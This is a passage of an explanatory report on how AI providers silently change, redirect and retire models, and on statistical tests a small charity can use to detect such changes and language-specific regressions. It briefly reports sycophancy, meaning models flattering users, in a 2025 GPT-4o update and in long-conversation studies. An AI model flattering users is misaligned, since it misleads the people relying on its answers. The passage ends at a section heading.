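Press reports added figures of uneven value. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of a security firm who had measured a 47% drop in code quality. It also reports that another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 51% with the much older Opus 4.1, which is almost no change. Dismissing the complaints would also have been a mistake, but according to Nolan, Anthropic's early replies implied that users were largely to blame.

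Many people who get bad answers never report them. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give poor feedback to chatbots, found that participants often withdrew from a conversation that had gone wrong instead of explaining the problem. People harmed by flattery are even less likely to complain, since they may enjoy it. No one is watching automated work at all, and one user quoted by InfoQ warned that its errors go unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

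A complaint is more useful when it includes evidence from the response itself. In August 2026, users in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* found the label GPT-5.5-mini in ChatGPT's response data, although the screen showed GPT-5.6 Sol. A user in another thread, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault that sent about 3% of turns in two paid modes to the smaller model. By contrast, an OpenAI status notice from May 2026, copied in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), mentioned only reports of the model "performing worse for some users", so a deployer couldn't tell whether its own users were affected.

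### What the providers changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run them continuously on live servers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. After the 2026 incident, it promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when Anthropic gave it the code that had caused the bug and enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

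OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that poor behaviour could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. It also reports that, in early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Automated monitoring can also quickly catch problems that a provider already measures. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller model, after less than a week because its monitoring tools detected more flagged content.

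New tests are most useful against faults similar to the ones that prompted them. Anthropic's improved evaluations did not prevent its 2026 incident, which arose in a product rather than on the servers. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and did not restore it for 25 days.

Sycophancy has also proved hard to remove without side effects. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models in long conversations and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures it identified came after the first reply, so a test that ends after one reply would miss most of them. A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the same prompt raised that model's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% in scenarios that test whether a model can validate a user appropriately, a regression that a provider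 measuring only sycophancy would have missed.

Privacy rules limit how far any provider can investigate. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. This protects users, but in 2025 it kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Providers therefore have the most difficulty helping users who don't report problems. OpenAI made reports more informative by linking Codex feedback to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation.

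If the charity reports a bad answer, it could have to send the provider a client's debts or immigration status. It can instead invent a Somali message that produces the same fault and report that, along with the time, the model name and the settings. This won't always work, because a fault that depends on the server or the batch size may not appear when the charity sends the message again.

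## What providers promise about versions, changes and retirement

Anthropic and OpenAI explained the faults of 2025 and 2026 after users had complained about them. To prepare for a change, a deployer needs to know which changes its provider will announce, how long a version will stay available and what stays the same when it pins a version. Providers answer these questions, if at all, in changelogs, retirement schedules, contracts and safety reports. Two studies from 2026 compared such documents across companies.

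### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions on what a provider tells the public about its model versions. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One of them answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for every score. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently. When every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

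| What the provider offers the public | Providers |
|---|---:|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that deployers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
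| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to tie a served response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives the count for behaviour changes as "four of nine" in words but as 3/9 in the code that follows, so the count is uncertain. The scores for each provider are in a separate spreadsheet. On either count, most providers announce new models and prices but not changes to models that deployers already use.

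Total scores ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chat applications didn't apply to it, so its share of the available points (62.9%) is slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.2%). Meta's hosted service had a waiting list during part of the study, which limited what the rater could check. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score means little public information, not misconduct. A high total doesn't necessarily help the charity, since a provider also earns points for features such as a machine-readable list of models.

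The last row of the table matters to anyone who chooses a model based on its published tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't link these names to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the snapshot offered in the API. Anthropic comes closest to linking its tests to the released model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest found across several internal versions. The model name in a response is only the provider's own statement, and an outsider can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match the ones in the evaluation.

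### Names that outlast the model

DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, offered the alias `deepseek-chat` from May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, about one every two months. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that the name would stop working on 24 July and would point to its V4-Flash model until then. It later upgraded the V4-Flash endpoint to a version with the same structure and size but new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers. Test results for `deepseek-chat` from May 2024 would therefore have been of little use in judging the model behind that name two years later.

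Requests for a model with a version number in its name may later go to a different model. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it retired the model and redirected all requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. On the same day, it redirected `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. The changelog contains no advance notice of either redirect.

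Google disclosed these updates, naming the versions and the date, but deployers had to read the changelog to find out. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that providers disclose such switches on their websites and not in the model's response.

Other providers let requests to a retired snapshot fail. The charity's service would then stop for everyone until someone changed the model name, but the charity would notice at once. After a redirect, the service keeps running, and if the new version is worse in Somali, the people who write in Somali may be the only ones able to notice.

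It is technically possible to tie a name to one exact model. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents. Changing even one bit changes the code. A deployer that tests a version and notes its hash can request the same hash months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other fifteen companies they examined (the nine providers and six other hosts). A hash doesn't cover the hardware or the batch size, and the deployer still relies on Replicate to run the version requested.

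### What a pin leaves out

For the charity, the safest choice is still a pinned snapshot. Facchini, who also re-audited a pinned model after a year, analysed 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the model host Together AI. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so nobody has measured whether a second reader would agree.

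Four of the six companies offer pinned names. According to Facchini, only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned name will stay the same, and even that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic also says that sampling logic, the software that picks each token, can change.

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, after the model had been unavailable since 12 June. A deployer that had pinned Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks, and then got back a system that might refuse different requests.

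Most changes of this kind have no public date. OpenAI says it updates the numerical settings of its servers perhaps a few times a year. It can return each response with a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. The code also changes when the deployer alters its request, so the charity would have to compare fingerprints from identical requests. Facchini found that providers generally give dates for replacing or retiring a model, but not for changing how they serve an unchanged one.

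Pinning the model doesn't stop the interface from changing either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model, including older ones that used to accept it. The charity should record the API version along with the snapshot and treat a change to either as a reason to test.

### How much notice deployers get

Pinning buys time until the provider retires the snapshot. These are the minimum notice periods that companies state for generally available models, with recent cases:

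| Company | Stated minimum | Notice in recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date |

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It promises six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires less, but Facchini found no stated reason for the shorter notice. Mistral also promises six months' notice in its *Model lifecycle policy*, but according to Facchini, it gave notice for Mistral Large 2411 on 27 February 2026 and retired the model on 31 May.

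Facchini concludes that providers gave less notice than their own minimum in both cases where a comparison was possible. Both cases come from the few models in Facchini's audit, and other retirements look better. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5. Anthropic has announced retirements on eleven dates since September 2024, each with at least 60 days' notice, but its notice has become shorter. The two announcements in the first half of 2025 gave about six months, and the six since December 2025 gave 60 to 62 days.

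None of these periods is part of a contract. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice for a particular model, and every contract lets the provider change or end the service. Google's terms let it discontinue an API at any time without liability. Mistral's terms promise "reasonable" notice but don't specify a number of days. OpenAI's terms let a customer leave if OpenAI materially reduces what the service does, which doesn't help a customer who wants to keep the old model. Enterprise contracts, which aren't public, may offer more protection.

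The length of the notice limits how much evidence a deployer can gather. Suppose the charity receives 10,000 messages a year, of which 200 are in Somali. About 33 Somali messages would arrive in 60 days, 50 in three months and 100 in six months. If the charity starts collecting test cases only when the notice arrives, it may have very few by the time it has to choose a replacement.

Some of the monitoring takes very little effort. Software can automatically request OpenAI's list of models, which includes any scheduled shutdown dates. A short script could check the list every week and email the person responsible. Anthropic emails customers who actively use a model it is about to retire, and it publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, so a deployer can plan much further ahead than 60 days.

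A host may keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Moving to Bedrock could have given a deployer 143 more days with the model. But filters and other settings can differ between hosts, so the deployer would have needed to test the move.

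### What changelogs report about subgroups

A deployer that reads every announcement still learns little about how updates affect small groups of users. Google's changelog from November 2025 to October 2026 consists mainly of launches, new features and retirements. It sometimes describes behaviour, for example that Gemini 3.6 Flash resolves complaints about long-winded answers. No entry compares a model's results with the previous version's for a language, topic or group of users. OpenAI's November 2026 changelog entries announcing GPT-6 Cyber and new image models describe what customers can do with the models and don't mention anything that got worse.

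Where providers publish comparisons, they usually give one score per benchmark. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares that model with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it replaced on 8 October, on seven benchmarks. Six scores rose, including one for work in a computer terminal, which went from 81.6% to 90.8%. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. A deployer whose requests Google had redirected to the new model could tell from these scores that programming had probably improved on average, but not whether advice in Somali had.

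System cards, the long safety reports that accompany major models, contain more detail. Among the examples in Abraham and Bucknall, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports changes in refusal rates since Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 splits its safety scores by category of harmful content. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 reports results for malicious requests in several languages. These breakdowns cover how a model handles dangerous requests, so they would not show whether it had become worse at an ordinary task such as explaining an eviction notice in Somali.

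Providers could publish results by language without revealing much about how they built a model. But they can't test every subgroup that matters to some deployer, or measure whether an answer about housing law meets a charity's standards. Better changelogs would help the charity decide what to test first, though it would still have to run the tests.

### The case for and against freezing models

Deployers have good reasons to want old versions to stay available. While both versions are running, the charity can send them the same messages and compare the answers before any client depends on the new one. It can also choose a quiet week for the move. Users who depend on an old model may be too few to affect the average. OpenAI (2026) restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users said they needed more time to move certain uses, such as coming up with creative ideas.

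Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If OpenAI had frozen the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, its users would have kept getting flattering answers. If the old version answers poorly in Somali and the new one answers well, pinning the old version delays the improvement for the people the charity is worried about. Providers also need to respond to newly discovered misuse, and a filter that protected only the latest model would leave every older one open to attack.

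Each version that a provider keeps available takes up computing capacity that the provider could use for other versions. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to migrate and takes models away from researchers in the middle of long studies. An OpenAI email that a user copied into the forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives two other reasons, greater reliability and a simpler choice of models.

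Providers have options between keeping every model available forever and replacing models at will. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers already using them, which saves capacity without forcing existing deployers to move. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, though a small charity probably couldn't afford it. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point.

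The safety argument against pinning is weaker than it seems, because a provider can update a filter without changing the model's weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This protects the public and keeps most of the model's behaviour stable. But a new filter can also cause regressions, for instance by blocking harmless Somali messages that it misclassifies. Urgent safety fixes therefore justify changing a pinned system without long notice, but rarely justify leaving the change out of the changelog afterwards.

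### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date and to give organisations that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". A charity that builds its own service on a model may instead count as the provider of that service, and the duty to share information is meant for such providers.

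The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps providers comply, adds detail on documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that these rules depend on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining them. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and doesn't settle whether a provider must report a new system prompt, filter or routing rule, none of which requires training.

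Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the model behind a service. If the charity's service counted as high-risk under the Act, the charity would have to monitor it for as long as it ran, while the provider could still change the model on its own schedule. Facchini describes this as a gap in the law's design and does not claim that any provider has broken the law.

Some providers already publish part of what a deployer would need. Mistral labels each release in a model family as a base model, a version or an update. For example, it classes Mistral Medium 3.1 as an update and 3.5 as a new version. It also offers downloadable documentation for Mistral Large 3.0. A deployer can learn from the labels that a model has changed, but not which of its answers are different.

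### Triggers for disclosure

To replace the vague terms in current rules, Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a marked change in refusals or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
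| Component | A new system prompt, filter, router, tool or computing budget | Log the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would probably help the charity most, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a difference in quality. If Anthropic had logged its 29 August 2025 load-balancing change the same day, deployers who saw worse answers from Sonnet 4 could have reported a likely cause. They would not have learned from the log that the change was harmful, because Anthropic considered it routine.

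The other two triggers could easily miss a small subgroup. The charity's 30-point loss in Somali would barely move an overall score, so it would stay below any threshold a provider is likely to accept. A drift test would catch the loss only if it included enough Somali prompts and someone looked at those separately. Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count.

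Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to resist fixed thresholds, which add costs, expose companies to audits and limit their freedom to adjust a service quickly. A provider might also tune its models to do well on the reference prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Abraham and Bucknall answer the cost objection by pointing to aviation, medicines and medical devices, where companies already have to report changes and repeat evaluations.

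A provider that often adjusts filters and routing could produce more log entries than a small organisation can read, so each entry would need to list the models and kinds of request affected. Detailed notes on a filter could also help people get around it. A provider could reduce that risk by publishing the date and the affected models without describing the new rule.

Contracts can prevent outsiders from checking what providers disclose. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses against building competing products. The exceptions are Meta, DeepSeek and AI21. Cohere, which scored well for openness, prohibits use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

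A charity that tests its own service is an unlikely target for such clauses, but it might hesitate to publish its findings. Other organisations with Somali-speaking clients would then have to discover the same regression themselves. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking for auditing, governance or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

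## Cheap tests that an endpoint has changed

Changelogs leave out many changes to filters, routing and server settings, so deployers have to look for these themselves. The charity could have a volunteer mark Somali answers every day, but few organisations can spare the time. A change detector is a cheap test that repeatedly sends the same short requests to an endpoint and compares the new replies with earlier ones. It checks whether the endpoint has changed, without judging the quality of its replies.

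### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token. It is 0 for a token that is certain and falls as the token becomes less likely, to about −0.51 for a probability of 60% and −6.9 for 0.1%. Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the generated token.

A tester can detect a small change much sooner from log probabilities than from the text. Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 60% to 58%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need roughly 9,500 replies from before the update and another 9,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The log probability moves from −0.51 to −0.54, and if it is otherwise steady, the tester could detect that change in a handful of replies.

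In practice it fluctuates a little, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature 0. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by comparing averages:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" every hour, ask for one token of output and save the log probabilities.
2. Take two sets of replies, such as yesterday's 24 and today's 24.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
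4. Average each token's log probability within each set, then average the gaps between the two sets:

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i(old) − a_i(new)|

Here n is the number of tokens, and a_i is the average log probability of token i. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the old set and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the new one, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2. To see whether chance could produce such a value, the researchers pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If S is rarely as large in these random splits as in the real comparison, the endpoint has probably changed.

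They tested the method on 58 altered copies of each of five open models, made by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The method's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that used 100 algebra questions. The error margins overlap, so the clearer advantage is the price. Sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices they used, while asking all the algebra questions once an hour costs $332. Each comparison used ten replies from each version, so a deployer that sends one request an hour would need ten hours to collect enough replies after a change.

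Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of true changes to check their results against, so they set a strict threshold. S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable because anyone can download the weights. Most of the tracked endpoints served open-weight models, so the count alone exaggerates the difference between open-weight and closed models, and rates by provider are a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly serve closed models, had three suspected changes (none at OpenAI) in 11.3 endpoint-years of tracking, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The seven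 other providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

No provider confirmed a change. When the researchers asked about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by the host Chutes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts between text and tokens.

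The main obstacle is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also block one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

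A second method from the same research group needs only the text of the replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call it B3IT, for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the model's first choice. The method has five steps:

1. Send many very short prompts to the endpoint, three times each, at temperature 0 or as close to it as the endpoint allows. Ask for one token back.
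2. Keep any prompt that produces more than one first token, and stop after finding five.
3. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record which tokens appear.
4. At each later check, send each prompt three more times.
5. Compare the new tokens with the recorded ones. A mismatch suggests that the endpoint has changed.

Near-ties are useful because at a low temperature a tiny change in the scores can decide which token wins. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by a small amount δ relative to the second token's. For two tokens, the paper's general formula for the strength of the evidence in each reply reduces to:

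(signal / noise)² = p × (1 − p) × δ² / T²

Here p is the first token's probability and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p is 1/2 at every temperature, so p × (1 − p) stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit as T approaches 0. If one token is clearly ahead, p approaches 1 as T falls, and p × (1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls toward 0 and the evidence disappears.

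For example, take two tied tokens and raise the first one's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice in a few replies. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. If the first token had already been ahead by a full point, its probability would be almost exactly 100% at both low temperatures, before and after the change.

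Chauvin and colleagues think that rounding and run-to-run variation on the servers make exact ties common in practice, even though scores can take so many values that ties should be extremely rare. B3IT therefore uses the same randomness that makes single answers hard to compare.

Step 5 needs refining when each check has only three replies per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time even if the endpoint hasn't changed. With five such prompts, there is a 76% chance of this happening on at least one. In their experiments, the researchers therefore measured how far the tokens' shares had moved on each prompt, and averaged this distance over the prompts. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. For example, if two tokens had 50% each and one now has 100%, the distance is 0.5.

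On altered copies of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that also needs only text, a temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT costs about the same per request as Log Probability Tracking, which costs $0.14 a year because it makes one request an hour instead of 15.

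An AUC of 0.9 is not high enough to trust every alarm. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms.

The researchers also searched for near-ties on 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that reply only after some reasoning, which uses extra tokens. Between 66% and 69% had the five near-ties the standard test uses.

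These endpoints were all inexpensive, so the figures may not apply to the providers' most capable models. B3IT doesn't work on models with a fixed temperature, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One case matches the public changelog of Together AI, which redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B on 29 January 2026. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model on 23 January, and these hosts may have done something similar, but Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what other companies did. The researchers found no public explanation for the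 other five.

For an endpoint with a fixed temperature, a test from October 2026 may suit a deployer better. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. With five such questions and 250 requests in total, the test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers estimated costs for four of the models, at $0.003 to $0.048 per test. They designed the test to check whether a reseller serves the model it advertises, but the charity could use it to compare its endpoint's current replies with earlier ones.

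### Testing whole answers or a chosen behaviour

A change can leave the first token alone and still affect the rest of the answer, for instance by making answers shorter. Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced, compares longer stretches of text. The deployer collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the endpoint, and as many from a reference, which can be the same endpoint at an earlier date. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates:

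average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

If nothing has changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to 0. In simulations with models that the researchers had compressed or otherwise altered, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost at most $0.93, so daily audits would cost at most about $340 a year.

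In return for the extra cost, the deployer can use its own prompts. If the charity ran the test on 25 Somali messages, an alarm would show that the Somali answers had changed, but not that they had become worse. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming task, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

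Behavioural shift auditing measures a behaviour that the deployer chooses. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start with software that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The auditor also sets a tolerance, ε, for how much the scores may shift. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a program bets on the difference between their scores. It begins with a stake of 1, and each prompt multiplies the stake by:

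(1 + f(old score) − f(new score)) / exp(ε)

The function f is a small neural network that learns from the earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version. If the scores have shifted by no more than the tolerance, no choice of f can make the stake grow on average. The chance of a false alarm, where the stake reaches 20 anyway, is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The auditor can therefore check after every batch of prompts and declare a change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tolerance is 0, and f gives 0.2 for the old score and 0.1 for the new one on every prompt, the stake grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 prompts.

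Larger changes take fewer prompts to detect. The test detected the difference between translations by Llama 3 and those by Aya-23, a much better translator, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. It was also used to compare the toxicity of Llama 3 with that of copies whose safety training had been removed. For the copies closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts.

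The translation result also shows that a detected change can be an improvement, so the auditor has to look at the scores to see which way they moved. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes. If 2% of a set of 2,000 prompts are in Somali, that is only 40 prompts, and the test could easily miss a loss confined to them. The charity could test with Somali prompts alone, but it would need software that can score advice in Somali.

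| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | Probabilities of the first token | Log probabilities | 1 request an hour, $0.14 a year |
| B3IT | First tokens on near-tied prompts | A temperature at or near 0 | 15 requests per check, $2.20 a year if hourly |
| Model Equality Testing | Longer answers | Text from before and after | 200 to 250 answers per audit, under $1 |
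| Behavioural shift auditing | Scores for one behaviour | Text from both versions and scoring software | About 100 to 2,000 prompts |

### False alarms from infrastructure

A more sensitive detector also flags more changes that don't matter. For example, B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 for models fine-tuned on a single example, and so little training is unlikely to affect the housing advice a model gives.

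A hardware change can also set off an alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a detector that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm correctly detected a change in the system, but it did not indicate that any user had received worse answers.

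Some endpoints vary so much that a detector is of little use. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model on the host DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the same model on its developer's own service raised none. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to several kinds of machine, which would make its replies vary constantly.

A deployer that wants to detect updates should compare an endpoint with its own past outputs, because comparing two hosts of the same model makes false alarms more likely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same open models on different serving software and chips and got slightly different log probabilities. They also sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, with settings that should always give the most likely token. The answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

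The deployer can also trigger an alarm by changing its own configuration. Miao and colleagues found that for some models even a minor change made their test report a difference, although the model was the same. The charity should keep its test requests separate from its working system prompt, or record a new baseline whenever it edits that prompt.

Detectors can also miss serious faults. At the initial rate of Anthropic's August 2025 routing error (0.8% of requests), a deployer that sent one test request an hour would have reached a faulty server about once every five days, and the day's average would have hidden it. A test that sends only the letter "x" wouldn't trigger a new filter that blocks Somali messages by mistake, and a one-token test can't detect faults that appear only late in a long conversation.

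### From an alarm to a subgroup test

An alarm from "x" or a list of colours would look the same whether Somali accuracy had fallen or risen by 30 points. The charity has to run a slower test to find out who is affected, and the detector can help it decide when. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using Log Probability Tracking this way, as a frequent, cheap check that leads to a fuller investigation.

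After an alarm, the charity could proceed as follows:

1. Repeat the check a few hours later, to rule out chance or a brief fault.
2. Read the provider's changelog and status page, and check whether anyone at the charity has changed a setting.
3. If the difference persists, run the regression suite (a fixed set of test cases) and score the Somali cases separately.
4. Compare the results with answers saved before the alarm. If the Somali answers are worse, switch to another snapshot if one is available, or send Somali messages to a person.
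5. If the answers are no worse, keep the new system and record a new baseline for the detector.

The fourth step works only if the charity saved its answers in advance. With B3IT, the charity may also need to search for new prompts in the last step, since a change to the model can break the old near-ties.

Under this arrangement, an endpoint would trigger about one alarm a year at the average rate in the Log Probability Tracking study, so a volunteer would mark the Somali answers once or twice a year instead of every week. On an endpoint as variable as DeepInfra's, alarms would come too often for anyone to follow up, and a fixed schedule would be better.

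Even with a stable endpoint, the charity shouldn't rely on alarms alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models to label data, recommends repeating a fixed set of test items whenever the provider, version or settings change. For long projects, it also suggests regular checks, for example every three months. A quarterly run could reveal a loss in Somali that the detector missed.

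## How many test cases a small subgroup needs

After a change detector raises an alarm, the charity runs its test messages through the old and new versions of the model, and the Somali answers look worse. It then has to work out whether chance could explain the difference. That depends on the number of Somali messages in the test set, and hardly at all on the set's total size.

Suppose the charity tests 1,000 messages drawn at random from its inbox. About 20 are in Somali. The old version gets 18 of them right and the new version 12:

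| Somali messages | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 11 | 7 |
| Old version wrong | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy has fallen by 30 points, with seven negative flips and one positive flip. This is weaker evidence of a real loss than the size of the drop suggests.

### The exact paired test

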